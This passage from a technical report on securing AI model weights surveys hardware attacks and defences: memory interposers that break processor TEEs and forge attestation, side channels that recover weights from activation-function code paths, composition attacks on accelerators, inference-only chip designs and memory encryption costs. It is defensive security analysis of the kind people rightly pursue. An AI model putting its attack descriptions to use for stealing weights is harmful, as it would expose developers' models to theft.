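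Some information leaves the H100's protected area even when its protections work as designed. Elsiejang1 notes that certain control messages and synchronisation data between host and GPU remain unencrypted, and that the timing of memory transfers could leak information. Someone who controls the host might use these signals to infer how busy the model is or how long its answers are, but recovering the weights would be much harder.

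### Attacks on the processor's memory

In 2025, two groups of academic researchers used three attacks to show that the processor's TEE, on which step 4 depends, fails against someone who can open the server. Each group built an interposer, a small circuit board that fits between a memory module and its socket and can monitor or alter the data passing between them.

The Battering RAM device cost $50, according to its inventors' website (quoted in The Hacker News, 2025). *Security Highlight* (2025), by the electronic test equipment maker Keysight, puts the cost of Battering RAM and a second attack, WireTap, at between $50 and $1,000. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) describes the third attack, the only one of the three to target DDR5, the current type of server memory. The equipment for it, some of it second-hand, cost under $1,000, whereas earlier research had put such a set-up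 at around $170,000.

| Attack | Equipment cost | Memory | Processor TEEs attacked | What the researchers obtained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | $50 | DDR4 | Intel SGX, AMD SEV-SNP | Power to read and write memory protected by SGX |
| WireTap | Up to $1,000 | DDR4 | Intel SGX | Secrets inferred from encrypted memory, including attestation keys |
| TEE.fail | Under $1,000 | DDR5 | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP | Intel attestation keys, and signing keys from an AMD virtual machine |

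SGX protects a single program, whereas TDX and SEV-SNP protect whole virtual machines of the kind in step 2.

Battering RAM actively tampers with the processor's memory requests. The device behaves like an ordinary connector while the server starts, so it passes the start-up checks. Later the attacker flips a switch, and the device redirects requests for protected memory to places the attacker controls. WireTap and TEE.fail only observe memory traffic. They exploit a weakness in the encryption, which turns the same value at the same address into the same ciphertext every time. An observer who sees a ciphertext repeat knows that the data has repeated, and can gradually build a dictionary that matches ciphertexts to values.

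Chuang and colleagues used such a dictionary to recover an Intel attestation key while the processor was signing a single document. They also needed control of the host's operating system, but TEEs are supposed to withstand attackers who have that control. According to press coverage quoted in Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025), the attack took three minutes.

The weakness came from a choice about memory size. An earlier version of SGX, for personal computers, used stronger encryption but could protect only 512 megabytes. Intel used weaker encryption on servers so that it could protect up to a terabyte. Chuang and colleagues write that protecting that much memory with the stronger guarantees needs further research. Designers of a secure weight module face the same problem with even larger memories, which the chip must also read much faster.

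### From the processor to the GPU

With the stolen Intel key, Chuang and colleagues could sign false reports that any machine they chose was a genuine, fully updated TEE. They could also present the attestation of an Nvidia GPU in a different computer as their own. They then tested two applications built on dstack, a toolkit for running software in Intel TEEs. Both applications, one of which was a front end for a language model, passed Nvidia's attestation while running without any TEE protection.

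The danger for a developer is in step 4, where a key server that accepted the false report would send the weight key to an ordinary machine under the attacker's control. The attacker could then decrypt a stolen copy of the weight file. Chuang and colleagues did not steal a model this way, read a GPU's memory, or extract a key from a GPU. Their result affects GPUs indirectly, because a false processor report can expose the weights even when the GPU's own hardware works perfectly.

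An attacker with access to the server that runs the model may not need a false attestation report. Chuang and colleagues also attacked a blockchain system called Secret and read one of its private keys out of the TEE without using Intel's attestation key. In step 4, the virtual machine holds a similar private key, which decrypts the message from the key server. The same technique might recover that key, though nobody has reported trying this against an inference server.

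The stricter design, in which only the GPU can obtain the weight key, would close both routes. The key server would encrypt the weight key for one particular GPU, so a copied attestation from that GPU would be useless on any other machine, and the processor would hold no usable key to steal. This is one reason the draft SL5 standard calls for accelerators that control access to their own memory. Thiergart and colleagues write that on Blackwell, both memory isolation and the checking of code still depend on the processor's TEE.

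### How the manufacturers replied

Intel and AMD did not dispute the results. Intel (2025) replied that its memory encryption was never meant to stop such attacks, as it had stated in 2021, so it would not issue a CVE, the public identifier normally given to a security flaw. It added that an integrity-checking mode on some newer Xeon processors gives extra protection against attacks like Battering RAM. Intel (2025) kept this position in a further statement when TEE.fail appeared. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) states that AMD plans no mitigation, because SEV-SNP does not cover physical attacks.

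Software updates are unlikely to fix the weakness in existing processors. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel told them it could not change the memory-encryption engine of current chips by updating the chips' built-in code. The researchers expect interposers to keep working for the foreseeable future.

Many customers buy confidential computing because they do not want to trust whoever runs the machines, but that operator can usually open the server. Nvidia's architecture treats the cloud provider as untrusted, yet Thiergart and colleagues note that commercial threat models exclude physical attack, a limit manufacturers published before researchers demonstrated it. A developer who relies on both assumptions distrusts the cloud company's administrators but is still trusting the technicians who can physically reach the hardware.

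The Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group quoted by Pattern Labs and Anthropic, says a TEE should make access by a machine's operator "not an economically or logically viable attack". For the weights of a frontier model, an attack would have been economically viable even at the old estimate of $170,000, since training can cost tens of millions of dollars. The new attacks mainly let more attackers afford the equipment. RAND's OC3 class, with budgets of up to $1 million, could already afford it at $170,000, and at under $1,000 a single professional in the OC2 class can too.

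### Recovering weights without opening the server

*Activation Functions Considered Harmful* (Spielman, Oswald and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that recovered weights from a small neural network running inside Intel SGX, a TEE, without physical access. The attacker controlled the host's operating system, chose the inputs, and knew the program's source code and the network's architecture.

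SGX hides the contents of memory from the operating system, but not which pages (4-kilobyte blocks) of memory a program accesses. The operating system can also interrupt the program after every instruction. An attacker who controls the operating system can therefore record, step by step, which pages the program accesses.

That record can reveal the sums computed inside a neural network because of how programmers write ordinary mathematical functions. A neuron multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results together with a constant called the bias, and passes the sum through an activation function. Many activation functions use the exponential function, and common implementations of it follow different paths through the code for small, medium and large numbers. An attacker who can tell the paths apart can adjust an input until the program switches from one path to another, and at that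 point the attacker knows the hidden sum.

Two such points are enough for a neuron with a single input. Suppose the code changes path when the sum reaches 0.35 and again when it reaches 1.04, and the attacker finds that inputs of 2.0 and 4.3 produce these changes. If *w* is the weight and *b* the bias, then

2.0*w* + *b* = 0.35 and 4.3*w* + *b* = 1.04.

Subtracting the first equation from the second gives 2.3*w* = 0.69, so the attacker learns that *w* is 0.3 and *b* is −0.25 without reading any protected data.

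Spielman and colleagues applied the idea to a network with 11 inputs. They recovered every weight and bias in its first layer, with an average error below 1%, using about 20 runs for each weight. With 55 runs they got more than five decimal places right. An older method that uses only the network's outputs needs about 100 runs per parameter, and works on simpler networks. In deeper layers they recovered only some parameters, and only under certain conditions, because an attacker cannot set the inputs to those layers directly.

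The attack would be hard to apply to a frontier model. It targets a processor TEE, and Spielman and colleagues did not test it on a GPU. The number of runs also grows with the number of weights. Even if the method worked equally well in every layer, a model with a trillion weights would need 20 trillion runs. But the activation functions in large language models often use the exponential function too, and Spielman and colleagues found code with the same weakness in many popular machine-learning libraries.

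Programmers can fix this by writing functions that follow the same path whatever the data. Developers of cryptographic software learned to do so over many years of similar attacks, and Intel leaves it to developers to protect sensitive code in SGX the same way. Machine-learning libraries have been scrutinized much less for such leaks, because their developers were trying to make them fast. A chip built only for inference could avoid the problem if every operation took the same steps for every input.

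### Leaving physical security to the guards

The manufacturers' position implies that the chip should stop software attacks and the data centre should stop intruders. Intel tells users that they should understand the physical protection of the machines they trust. This is a reasonable answer to much of the evidence for a developer that runs its models in its own guarded buildings. An attacker trying to repeat TEE.fail on one of the developer's servers would have to get into the building, open the right machine, fit an interposer and take over the operating system. Many of the other attack routes in RAND's catalogue look easier.

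An attacker can forge an attestation report without access to the developer's building. They can buy a server with a suitable Intel processor, extract its attestation key and use the key to impersonate a trustworthy machine. A key server that accepts every genuine, up-to-date Intel processor will accept the forged report.

The remedy is to accept only machines on a list. Intel says that owners can show during attestation which machines they control, and Chuang and colleagues report that several blockchain projects have started to check the location or identity of individual processors. A developer with a known set of servers can keep such a list fairly easily. An attacker then has to target one of the listed machines, which are protected by guards.

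They are less useful against people who have a reason to be there. Technicians in a large data centre open servers and replace memory modules as part of their job. A device like Battering RAM's, which stays inactive during start-up, could also arrive inside a new or repaired server and be activated later. The attackers in the draft SL5 standard include insiders and people who tamper with equipment before delivery, and RAND's OC3 class already includes company employees.

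The argument is weakest when the model runs on somebody else's premises, and developers are moving toward such deployments. Nvidia announced that Google has made Gemini 3.0 available in preview on Dell servers with Blackwell GPUs at customers' own sites. Tech Edition's *Dell and NVIDIA build out on-premises stack for enterprise AI agents* reports that SpaceXAI will offer its latest models in a similar way. Nvidia's confidential computing is supposed to protect the model in both cases, and Nvidia writes that the model's provider "retains exclusive control of model weights" in such deployments. But the customer owns the server, employs the guards, and can take its time opening the machine.

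A bank that runs Gemini on its own premises has little reason to steal the model and much to lose if Google finds out. The risk of theft is higher in countries where the government could order local staff to help. Elsiejang1 points out that American export policy encourages companies to build AI data centres in partner countries, where local employees or state actors may be a threat.

RAND did not accept guards as a substitute for a tamper-resistant TEE even at SL4. Thiergart and colleagues want both tamper-protected accelerators and physically secure facilities, where entrances stop one person from following another through the door and nobody enters the most sensitive areas alone.

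## A chip that can only run the model

Even in a guarded building, a GPU protects weights poorly, because any program that can read them to run the model can also copy them. To multiply a weight by an input, a GPU program first loads the weight from memory into a register, a tiny store beside the arithmetic circuits. The next instruction can multiply the weight or write it to another address. The hardware controls which programs may read a region of memory, but not what they do with the weights afterwards.

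On small devices, an attacker may not need to run a program on the accelerator to steal the weights. *Tessera* (2026) describes an experiment on the Jetson AGX Xavier, an embedded computer whose processor and accelerator share one memory. Software on the processor recovered every weight of three small models through a standard operating-system interface, without exploiting any bug. Data-centre GPUs don't have this weakness because they have separate memory and can block the host from accessing it.

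### Composition attacks

Requiring every program to be signed limits what the chip can run, but an attacker could still steal the weights. In the composition attacks that Thiergart and colleagues describe, a compromised host extracts weights by combining approved operations, such as a multiplication and a transfer.

The host can do this because its software normally turns the model into a queue of tasks for the accelerator, as *Ascend-CC* (Dhar, Thorens and colleagues, 2024) explains. Each task specifies a program, the location of its data and some working space. A malicious host can add, remove or reorder tasks, or change the locations, so that part of the weights ends up among the results even though every program involved still has a valid signature.

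Testing can't rule this out because there are too many combinations. With 20 approved operations, there are about ten trillion possible sequences of ten, before counting the different memory locations each operation could use. A defender therefore has to fix the sequence in advance or prove a property that holds for every sequence.

### Ascend-CC: approving the whole sequence

Dhar and colleagues, who work at Huawei's Zurich research centre and ETH Zurich, fix the sequence. They modified the firmware and drivers of the Ascend 910A, a Huawei accelerator for data centres, and left its hardware unchanged. Their design keeps the host's processor out of the trusted computing base, so it should protect the weights even if an attacker controls the entire host. A model runs in six steps:

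1. The accelerator starts with firmware that the manufacturer has signed. Using an identity key burned into the chip, it agrees on one secret key with the model's owner and another with the customer.
2. The owner encrypts the weights and the programs that process them. The owner also computes a keyed fingerprint of the programs in their correct order, which nobody without the secret key can forge.
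3. The host copies the encrypted model to the accelerator, decides where in memory each program goes and queues the tasks. It sends the list of program addresses to the customer, who returns a keyed fingerprint of the list.
4. The host gives the order to run the model. Before decrypting anything, the accelerator cuts off the host's access to the model's memory and the task queue.
5. The accelerator checks that the queued tasks point to the listed addresses, and that the programs there are the owner's programs in the owner's order. If either check fails, it stops.
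6. The accelerator decrypts the weights and runs the model. It encrypts the answer with the customer's key, and only then lets the host read the memory that holds it.

A host gains nothing by interrupting the accelerator between these steps, because decryption starts only after the accelerator's memory manager confirms the lock. The firmware also blocks debugging commands that could reveal memory contents.

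The added work takes little time on large models. Dhar and colleagues generally measured less than 0.1% extra inference time on Llama models with 7 to 13 billion weights. On a model with 125 million weights, the slowdown was 0.91% for an input of about 2,000 tokens but 16% for 50 tokens, because less of the encryption can run during a short computation. Each model fitted on one accelerator with 32 gigabytes of memory, and each test handled one request at a time. A frontier model would need many accelerators, and the links between them would also need protection.

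Even with the host removed, the design relies on a small version of Linux running on the accelerator's control processor, and on firmware for locking and checking. A bug in either could expose the weights. The decrypted weights also sit in high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Dhar and colleagues argue informally that the design is secure but do not prove it, and they exclude side channels and model extraction.

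### Fused kernels

Fused kernels leave the host with far fewer steps to rearrange. If one kernel computes a whole layer of the model, the host can start it but can't insert a step in the middle. Intermediate results can stay inside the kernel's own working space, so no other program needs access to them. Engineers already fuse kernels for speed, because it reduces memory reads and writes.

Somebody also has to check that the kernel doesn't copy weights. The checking tool has to follow all the values that depend on the weights and show that each one goes only where the computation needs it, because a search for exact copies would miss weights that the kernel had scrambled or mixed with other numbers. Dhar and colleagues list one system that examines GPU programs before they run, a 2023 research design called Honeycomb, but it relies on a TEE in the host's processor.

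Even with such a tool, the GPU can still copy memory, so one harmful kernel that passes review and gets signed would be enough to expose the weights.

### The parts of an inference-only chip

Gekker and colleagues would avoid this problem with an accelerator that has no general-purpose instructions and is designed for transformers, the type of neural network behind today's large language models.

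The owner can write the weights into the **weight store** only once, so an attacker can't replace a few weights with chosen values and study how the answers change. Taken literally, "write-once" would also rule out updates and make it impossible to overwrite the weights during a break-in. A store that locked after loading, and accepted new weights only after a complete erasure, would avoid both problems. Gekker and colleagues don't settle this point.

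**Working memory and fixed pathways.** A separate working memory holds inputs, intermediate values and outputs. Fixed wiring connects it to the weight store, and Gekker and colleagues write that no weight data may leak into the processing region. The circuits that do the arithmetic can't meet this requirement literally, because a multiplier needs the weight and the input in the same place. A workable version would let raw weights reach the multipliers but send only the results to working memory.

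The chip has a limited set of commands, none of which copies memory from one place to another. Gekker and colleagues add two protections used in ordinary processors. Pointer authentication attaches a cryptographic tag to a memory address so the chip can detect a forged address, and control-flow integrity stops a program from jumping to an unapproved instruction. A chip with every step wired in would need neither protection, so they apparently expect theirs to run a small program.

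The bus is the set of shared wires that carries data around the chip. If weights and working data compete for it, a delay in one reveals something about the other. Temporal partitioning protects against this by giving each a fixed time slot, even when there is nothing to send. Some slots go unused, so the protection slows the chip.

The **runtime monitor** is a separate circuit that checks that the chip carries out only valid operations and raises a fault if it doesn't. Because the monitor is independent, a bug in the main controller should not disable it. The designers would have to decide how the chip responds to a fault. Shutting down would let an attacker who can trigger faults put the chip out of service, and a detailed error report might leak information.

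An accelerator can be divided into separate regions without slowing it much. Chen (2024), in *Security for AI and AI for Security*, presents AccShield, a prototype on a reprogrammable chip. AccShield gives each customer's small accelerator its own region and encrypts its connection to the host. These protections added about 4% to the running time of one neural-network layer and 0.9% to that of a small complete network. The figures are only a rough guide to how much the proposed chip would slow down, because AccShield separates customers from one another rather than weights from working data.

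Gekker and colleagues place both memories on the chip. A terabyte of weights would not fit on one chip, so a real device would need many chips or encrypted external memory.

### One transformer layer, step by step

A transformer represents each token as a vector, a list of often thousands of numbers, and passes it through a series of similar layers. On the proposed chip, a simplified layer might work like this:

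1. The token's vector is in working memory. The weight store sends three tables of weights to the multipliers, one block at a time, and each block overwrites the last. The multipliers apply the tables to the vector and write three new vectors, called the query, key and value, to working memory.
2. The chip compares the query with the keys of earlier tokens and uses the matches to blend their values. This step, the core of attention, uses no weights, so the weight store sends nothing.
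3. The multipliers apply another table of weights to the blended vector, and the chip adds the result to the original one.
4. The multipliers apply two or three larger tables, with an activation function in between. The chip adds this result too, and the sum becomes the input to the next layer.

After the last layer, the chip uses one more table to score every possible next token. It selects one and sends that token out.

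| Connection | What may pass |
|---|---|
| From outside to the weight store | The weights, during loading only |
| From the weight store to the multipliers | Raw weights |
| From the weight store to working memory or the output | Nothing |
| From the multipliers to working memory | Sums of weights multiplied by inputs |
| From working memory to the output | The selected token |

The wiring alone can't enforce this table, because a sum can equal a weight. Multiplying a vector that has a single 1 and zeros elsewhere by a weight matrix gives an exact copy of one row. The chip's real protection is that users supply only tokens. They can't choose the vector that enters a layer or read the one that leaves it. Researchers who study a model's workings would want an interface that returns these vectors, but that would weaken the protection.

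### What a proof would have to show

Computer scientists have a standard way to state that a secret doesn't affect what outsiders see, called non-interference. Let *W* be the weights and *x* any sequence of requests. Let View(*W*, *x*) be everything an outsider can observe, including the answers, their timing and any error messages. Full non-interference requires that, for every *x* and any two sets of weights *W* and *W′* of the same size,

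View(*W*, *x*) = View(*W′*, *x*).

Under this condition, an outsider could not tell if the weights were replaced with different ones. No useful model can meet it, because a useful model's answers have to depend on what it learned in training.

A weaker condition allows for the answers. Let Answer(*W*, *x*) be the tokens that the model is supposed to return. The chip must then satisfy:

if Answer(*W*, *x*) = Answer(*W′*, *x*), then View(*W*, *x*) = View(*W′*, *x*).

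If two models give the same answers to a series of requests, an outsider who sent those requests can't tell which model is on the chip. Measuring delays or sending malformed commands doesn't help, because the chip reveals nothing beyond the answers. Many models choose tokens partly at random, so *x* has to include the random numbers as well.

This condition is still hard to meet. Some models send each token through only a few groups of weights, known as experts. Two such models might reach the same answer through different experts. If one expert took longer to load, the timing would differ and the chip would fail the condition. Designers could make every route take equally long, but this would slow the chip somewhat.

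The weaker condition does not limit how much the answers reveal, which is the problem of the output interface. It also depends on how the designers define a permitted answer. If the specification allowed a command that returned all the weights, a chip with that command would pass. The specification therefore has to be short enough for people to read and check, which is easier for a chip with few commands.

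### How far verification has reached

The closest precedents are much smaller devices. In 2022 Anish Athalye, Frans Kaashoek and Nickolai Zeldovich of MIT used Knox, a framework they had built, to prove a condition of this kind for three simple HSMs. One generates one-time login codes and consists of about 3,000 lines of hardware description and 360 lines of software. The proofs cover timing as well as the values the devices return.

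An AI accelerator can have tens of billions of transistors, but verifying it would be easier than its size suggests because much of the chip consists of identical multipliers. Engineers could verify one multiplier and then prove that the copies are connected correctly. The controller, the memory interfaces and the links between chips are less regular and would probably take most of the work to verify.

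Gekker and colleagues want engineers to design the chip for verification from the start, because adding a proof to a finished design is much harder. Even a complete proof would apply only to the design, not to each manufactured chip. It would hold for a chip only if the factory built it as designed and its circuits behaved normally. An attacker with physical access might disturb the voltage or aim a laser at the chip to cause errors that the proof ruled out.

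### Weights fixed in silicon

Taalas, a Toronto company founded in 2023, builds an extreme form of fixed hardware, for speed rather than security. Its HC1 chip runs only Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, a small model whose roughly eight billion weights are part of the chip's physical layout. Taalas reports more than 17,000 tokens per second for a single user. The Kaitchup's *Taalas HC1* gives about 2,000 for Cerebras and 600 for Groq, two other makers of fast inference hardware, on the same model. According to CBINEWS's *AMD收购Taalas* (2026), Taalas says HC1 is 73 times as fast as Nvidia's H200 and uses a tenth of the power. heise online's *AI inference cast in silicon* describes HC1 as a technology demonstrator.

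AMD agreed in August 2026 to buy Taalas, as SiliconANGLE's *AMD acquires Taalas to hardwire AI models into silicon* (2026) reported. AMD intends to combine Taalas's technology with its own processors and GPUs.

An owner can't load a new model onto a finished HC1. According to CNX Software's *Taalas HC1 hardwired Llama-3.1 8B AI accelerator* (2026), users can change how much text the model considers at once, and can fine-tune it with low-rank adapters, small sets of extra weights that supplement the fixed ones. To produce a chip for a new model, Taalas changes only two of the more than 100 layers, and says this takes about two months. CBINEWS reports that a second chip, HC2, is aimed at models with around 20 billion weights. At 20 billion weights per chip, a trillion-weight model would take 50 chips.

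The fixed weights are not in ordinary memory that a remote attacker could read, but someone with the chip in a laboratory might be able to read them from its structure. Some older chips also have data built into their layout at the factory, and reverse engineers have long recovered it by stripping away the layers and photographing them under a microscope. HC1 would be far harder to read because it has 53 billion transistors on 815 square millimetres and is made with TSMC's 6-nanometre process, whose smallest features are too fine for an ordinary light microscope. Nobody appears to have published an attempt.

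There are good reasons to doubt that this difficulty would stop a state. An attacker has to succeed only once, can practise on several identical chips, and can probably tolerate some errors, because a model often still works when a small share of its weights is slightly wrong. If only two of the chip's layers differ between models, which makes new versions quick to produce, the thief can also concentrate on those two. HC1 doesn't test the defence, because Meta publishes Llama's weights and nobody needs to extract them from the chip.

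Hardwiring the weights also creates problems that storing them in memory does not. The factory needs the layout to make the chip, so the model's owner must trust the factory with the weights, and anyone who steals the layout files gets the weights too. A chip can't erase its own wiring when someone breaks in, and every discarded chip still contains its part of the model.

### The cost in flexibility

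Developers change their models more often than they replace their chips. OpenAI's first inference chip, Jalapeño, had a nine-month development cycle, which *Broadcom and OpenAI unveil custom-built Jalapeño inference processor* (Shilov, 2026) calls ultra-fast. OpenAI used AI in the design and halved the typical development time, according to *‘This is how AI should be used’* (Roach, 2026). Once a chip is developed, a company still has to manufacture it in quantity and install it, and will want to use it for years. Faster design makes a purpose-built secure chip more plausible, but the chip would need a new proof whenever its design changed.

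In Ascend-CC's tests, one version of Llama 3 stored its weights in bfloat16, a number format the Ascend 910A doesn't support. Software had to convert every weight during loading, which made that version the slowest to load of those tested. A general-purpose accelerator can work around such a mismatch, but a chip with a fixed set of operations might be unable to run the model at all.

The problem is smaller if the designers fix only the operations and leave the weights replaceable. Transformers, introduced in 2017, still spend most of their computation multiplying matrices. Developers more often change details such as the number format, the type of attention or the way a model chooses its experts. A chip with adjustable settings could accommodate some of these changes, although each setting adds cases that the proof has to cover.

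AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, expects GPUs to keep most of the AI chip market because they can support new models flexibly, according to 권 (2026), in *AMD, AI 추론용 맞춤칩 스타트업 '탈라스' 인수…엔비디아 추격*. AMD sells GPUs, but it is also buying the company with the least flexible chips, so her forecast isn't simply a defence of one product. A developer could run new models on GPUs and move them to restricted chips once the design had settled. Its newest model, probably the one a thief would most want, would then spend its first months on the less secure hardware.

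## Encrypting memory and chip-to-chip links at full speed

Even a chip that can only run the model has to fetch most of the weights from off the chip. An accelerator's processor die usually has only megabytes of memory, while high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which sits on separate dies, holds far more. Nvidia lists 288 gigabytes of HBM for its current Rubin GPU. At one byte per weight, a model with two trillion weights would need the HBM of seven of these GPUs, not counting the memory for customers' conversations.

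Someone who tapped the wires to HBM would see weights go by for every token. The links between accelerators also carry weights at times, such as when one GPU passes part of the model to another during loading. During inference they mostly carry intermediate vectors, but these can also reveal the weights. Suppose one GPU sends a vector *x* to a second GPU, which multiplies it by a table of weights *W* and returns *y* = *Wx*. An eavesdropper who collects as many independent pairs of *x* and *y* as *x* has entries can solve for every weight in *W*. If *x* has 8,192 entries, that takes 8,192 tokens, or a document of about 6,000 words. In real traffic, an activation function often comes between what a GPU receives and what it sends back, which complicates the calculation, but a designer still can't assume that the vectors are harmless.

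### How memory encryption works

Secure accelerator designs typically encrypt memory with AES, the standard cipher, in what cryptographers call counter mode. Xuan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SeDA*, describe the usual scheme. The chip keeps a secret key inside and writes each block of data as follows:

1. It raises the block's counter, or version number, by one.
2. It runs AES on the block's address and counter. The result is a string of random-looking bits, the pad.
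3. It combines the pad with the data by XOR, which flips a bit of the data wherever the pad has a 1, and sends the result to memory.
4. It computes an integrity tag, a short keyed fingerprint of the block, its address and its counter, and stores the tag in memory too.

If the data is 1011 and the pad is 0110, the chip XORs them and writes 1101 to memory. To read the block, the chip computes the same pad and applies XOR again, which turns 1101 back into 1011. It also recomputes the tag and stops if the result differs from the stored tag.

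The address makes identical blocks encrypt differently in different places, and the counter makes them encrypt differently each time the chip rewrites them. Server processors omit the counter, and the interposer attacks on their memory exploited that weakness. The tag is necessary because XOR hides data without protecting it from changes. Without a tag, an attacker who flips one encrypted bit flips the same bit of the weight, and could then watch how the model's answers change.

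A pad must never encrypt two different pieces of data. If it does, XORing the two encrypted versions cancels the pad and leaves the XOR of the originals, which reveals either original wherever the other is zero. Neural networks often contain many zeros. *Tessera* includes a proof that any scheme with a fixed counter leaks weights in this way.

Tags alone don't stop a replay attack, in which the attacker saves a block with its tag and counter, waits for the chip to overwrite them, and puts all three back. The tag still matches because it was made for that block and counter. The chip then works with stale data, perhaps weights from before an update. Replay can also break secrecy. If an attacker resets a counter from 9 to 5, the chip's next write reuses counter 6 and its pad. An attacker who recorded the earlier ciphertext can then cancel the pad.

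Designers prevent this with an integrity tree. One tag covers a group of counters, a higher tag covers a group of those tags, and so on up to a single root value on the chip, which the attacker can't reach. If an attacker restores an old counter, the check will fail at some level of the tree. These checks mean that one read from memory can require several more.

### What counters and tags cost

Intel's original SGX used a 56-bit counter and a 56-bit tag for every 64-byte block. Together they take 112 bits, or 14 bytes:

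14 ÷ 64 = 21.9%.

At that rate, a terabyte of weights needs about 219 gigabytes of counters and tags, which the chip also has to read. Rubin's HBM delivers 19.2 terabytes a second. If the chip read 14 bytes of counters and tags with every block, only about 15.8 terabytes a second would be weights, and the tree adds further reads.

Shortening the counters isn't a good way to save space. At a billion writes a second to the same block, a 56-bit counter lasts more than two years, but a 28-bit counter runs out in about a quarter of a second.

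It is better to store fewer counters and tags. Weights don't change during inference, so a whole model can share one counter kept inside the chip, which removes the need for an integrity tree. Larger blocks reduce the number of tags. An 8-byte tag adds 12.5% to a 64-byte block but only 0.2% to a 4,096-byte block. The chip then has to read all 4,096 bytes before it can check any of them, but this wastes little when it needs the whole table of weights anyway. The stored data from customers' conversations is harder to protect with low overhead because it changes with every token.

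### How many encryption engines a chip needs

AES processes data in 16-byte blocks. A fully pipelined engine, which starts a new block on every clock cycle, can process 24 gigabytes a second at 1.5 gigahertz. A Blackwell GPU, with memory traffic of about 8 terabytes a second, would need 333 such engines, and a Rubin GPU would need 800.

| Connection | Traffic per second | Engines needed |
|---|---|---|
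| HBM of one GPU at Blackwell's speed | 8 TB | 333 |
| HBM of one Rubin GPU | 19.2 TB | 800 |
| Links from one Rubin GPU to others | 3 TB | 125 |
| All HBM in a rack of 72 Rubin GPUs | 1,400 TB | about 58,000 |
| All GPU links in that rack | 216 TB | 9,000 |

AES engines are small, so encrypting this much traffic would take a small share of a chip's area and power. *Tessera* estimates that one engine handling 22.4 gigabytes a second would occupy 0.04 square millimetres and use 90 milliwatts on an older, 28-nanometre manufacturing process. Enough engines for Rubin's memory traffic would occupy about 34 square millimetres and use about 77 watts. The largest die a factory can normally print in one piece is around 850 square millimetres, so the engines would take up about 4% of it, and less on a modern process. For comparison with the 77 watts, Nvidia's previous-generation B300 ran with a power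 limit of 1,100 watts in one of the company's recent tests. These estimates leave out the circuits that compute tags and the wiring that spreads traffic over hundreds of engines.

Encryption need not add much delay either. The pad depends only on the key, address and counter, so the chip can compute it while it waits for memory to respond. When the data arrives, the chip only has to XOR it with the pad.

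At least one Nvidia product, the RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell Server Edition, already encrypts traffic between the GPU and its external memory in confidential mode, according to its release notes (Nvidia, 2025). That memory delivers about 1.6 terabytes a second, a twelfth of Rubin's bandwidth. Nvidia doesn't mention integrity tags or replay protection for this memory in the notes, so it may have only encryption, which adds less overhead than those protections.

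Jain, Go and Mahajan (2026) are more pessimistic in *CloakLM*, writing that Hopper and Blackwell GPUs leave weights unencrypted in HBM because encryption would impose a "prohibitive overhead" on every memory access. The arithmetic supports this claim for a scheme with a counter and tag for every 64 bytes, because reading them uses memory bandwidth, which often limits how fast a language model can produce tokens. It doesn't support the claim for encryption alone, or for weights that share a counter and are protected in large blocks.

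### Exploiting the order in which a network reads memory

A neural network usually reads the same tables of weights in the same order on every run, while an ordinary processor must allow for any program reading any address next. Earlier accelerator designs used this predictable order to compute counters on the chip, which removed both the stored counters and the tree. Xuan and colleagues try to remove most of the remaining overhead, the tags.

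Accelerators read a layer's data in rectangular pieces called tiles, which sometimes overlap. If the tagged blocks don't line up with the tiles, the chip reads and checks some data twice. Xuan and colleagues therefore choose a block size to suit each layer. They then XOR all the block tags in a layer into one layer tag, which is small enough to keep on the chip. XOR gives the same result in any order, so an attacker could rearrange the blocks without changing the layer tag. To prevent this, each block's tag also covers its position in the layer.

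They tested the design in simulation on two accelerators, one modelled on Google's first TPU, with 20 gigabytes a second of memory bandwidth, and one on Samsung's Exynos 990 phone chip, with 10. The 13 test networks included LeNet, which has about 60,000 weights, AlexNet, which has about 60 million, and a transformer. The results for the simulated TPU, compared with no protection, were:

| Scheme | What it reads from external memory besides data | Slowdown |
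|---|---|---|
| SGX-style, 64-byte blocks | Counters, tags and tree | 22.0% |
| SGX-style, 512-byte blocks | Counters, tags and tree | 8.5% |
| Counters worked out on chip, 64-byte blocks | Tags | 10.9% |
| Counters worked out on chip, 512-byte blocks | Tags | 4.3% |
| SeDA | Layer tags | Under 1% |

The SGX-style scheme with small blocks increased memory traffic by 30%, and SeDA increased it by 0.12%. However, SeDA detects tampering later, because the chip can't verify a layer until it has read all of it. Xuan and colleagues also propose a single tag for the entire model, which the chip can't verify until the run ends. A secure weight module would have to hold back each token until the check had passed.

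SeDA's method for using fewer AES engines looks unsafe. A 64-byte block needs four 16-byte pads, which normally take four runs of AES. SeDA runs AES once and XORs the result with different round keys, which AES derives from its main key. But XORing two of these pads cancels the AES result and leaves only the XOR of two round keys. An attacker who correctly guesses 32 bytes of one block, perhaps because they are all zeros, can learn that value. If the round keys are consecutive, the attacker can then use AES-128's published rules for deriving them to recover the main key and decrypt the whole memory. SeDA's savings on tags don't depend on this shortcut, so a designer could keep them and use the full number of engines.

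*Tessera* covers only encryption. Its engine sits between the memory and the accelerator of an embedded computer and decrypts 64 bytes at a time. It derives the counter from the address, so it fetches nothing extra. On three processors, computing a pad in software took 4 to 17 nanoseconds, while fetching data from memory took 39 to 72, so the pad can be ready before the data arrives. *Tessera* therefore projects a speed of 22.1 gigabytes a second, 98.4% of the memory's limit. An engine that waited for the data before starting AES would reach only 72% of full speed on the slowest of the three processors.

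No one has built the engine as a chip, and the projection leaves out details of memory scheduling. The models were small. ResNet-18, for example, takes up 47 megabytes. The design has no integrity tags, which *Tessera* describes as the most important gap to close before production.

### What changes in a data centre

Rubin's memory is almost a thousand times as fast as the memory in either study, so some parts that were negligible become substantial. *Tessera*'s engine needs a 2.2-kilobyte buffer to keep pads ready during a memory delay of 100 nanoseconds. At Rubin's speed, the same delay requires 1.9 megabytes, and fetches from GPU memory generally take several times as long as 100 nanoseconds.

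*Tessera*'s counter format is also too small. It numbers 64-byte blocks with 32 bits, enough for 275 gigabytes, which is slightly less than one Rubin GPU's memory. After that, the numbers start again and pads repeat. The format also doesn't distinguish the four 16-byte parts of a block, each of which needs its own pad. A designer can fix both problems by giving the block number more bits. *Tessera*'s scheme suits weights, which stay the same, but it would repeat pads for conversation data that the chip keeps rewriting. Preventing that would take additional bits for a version number.

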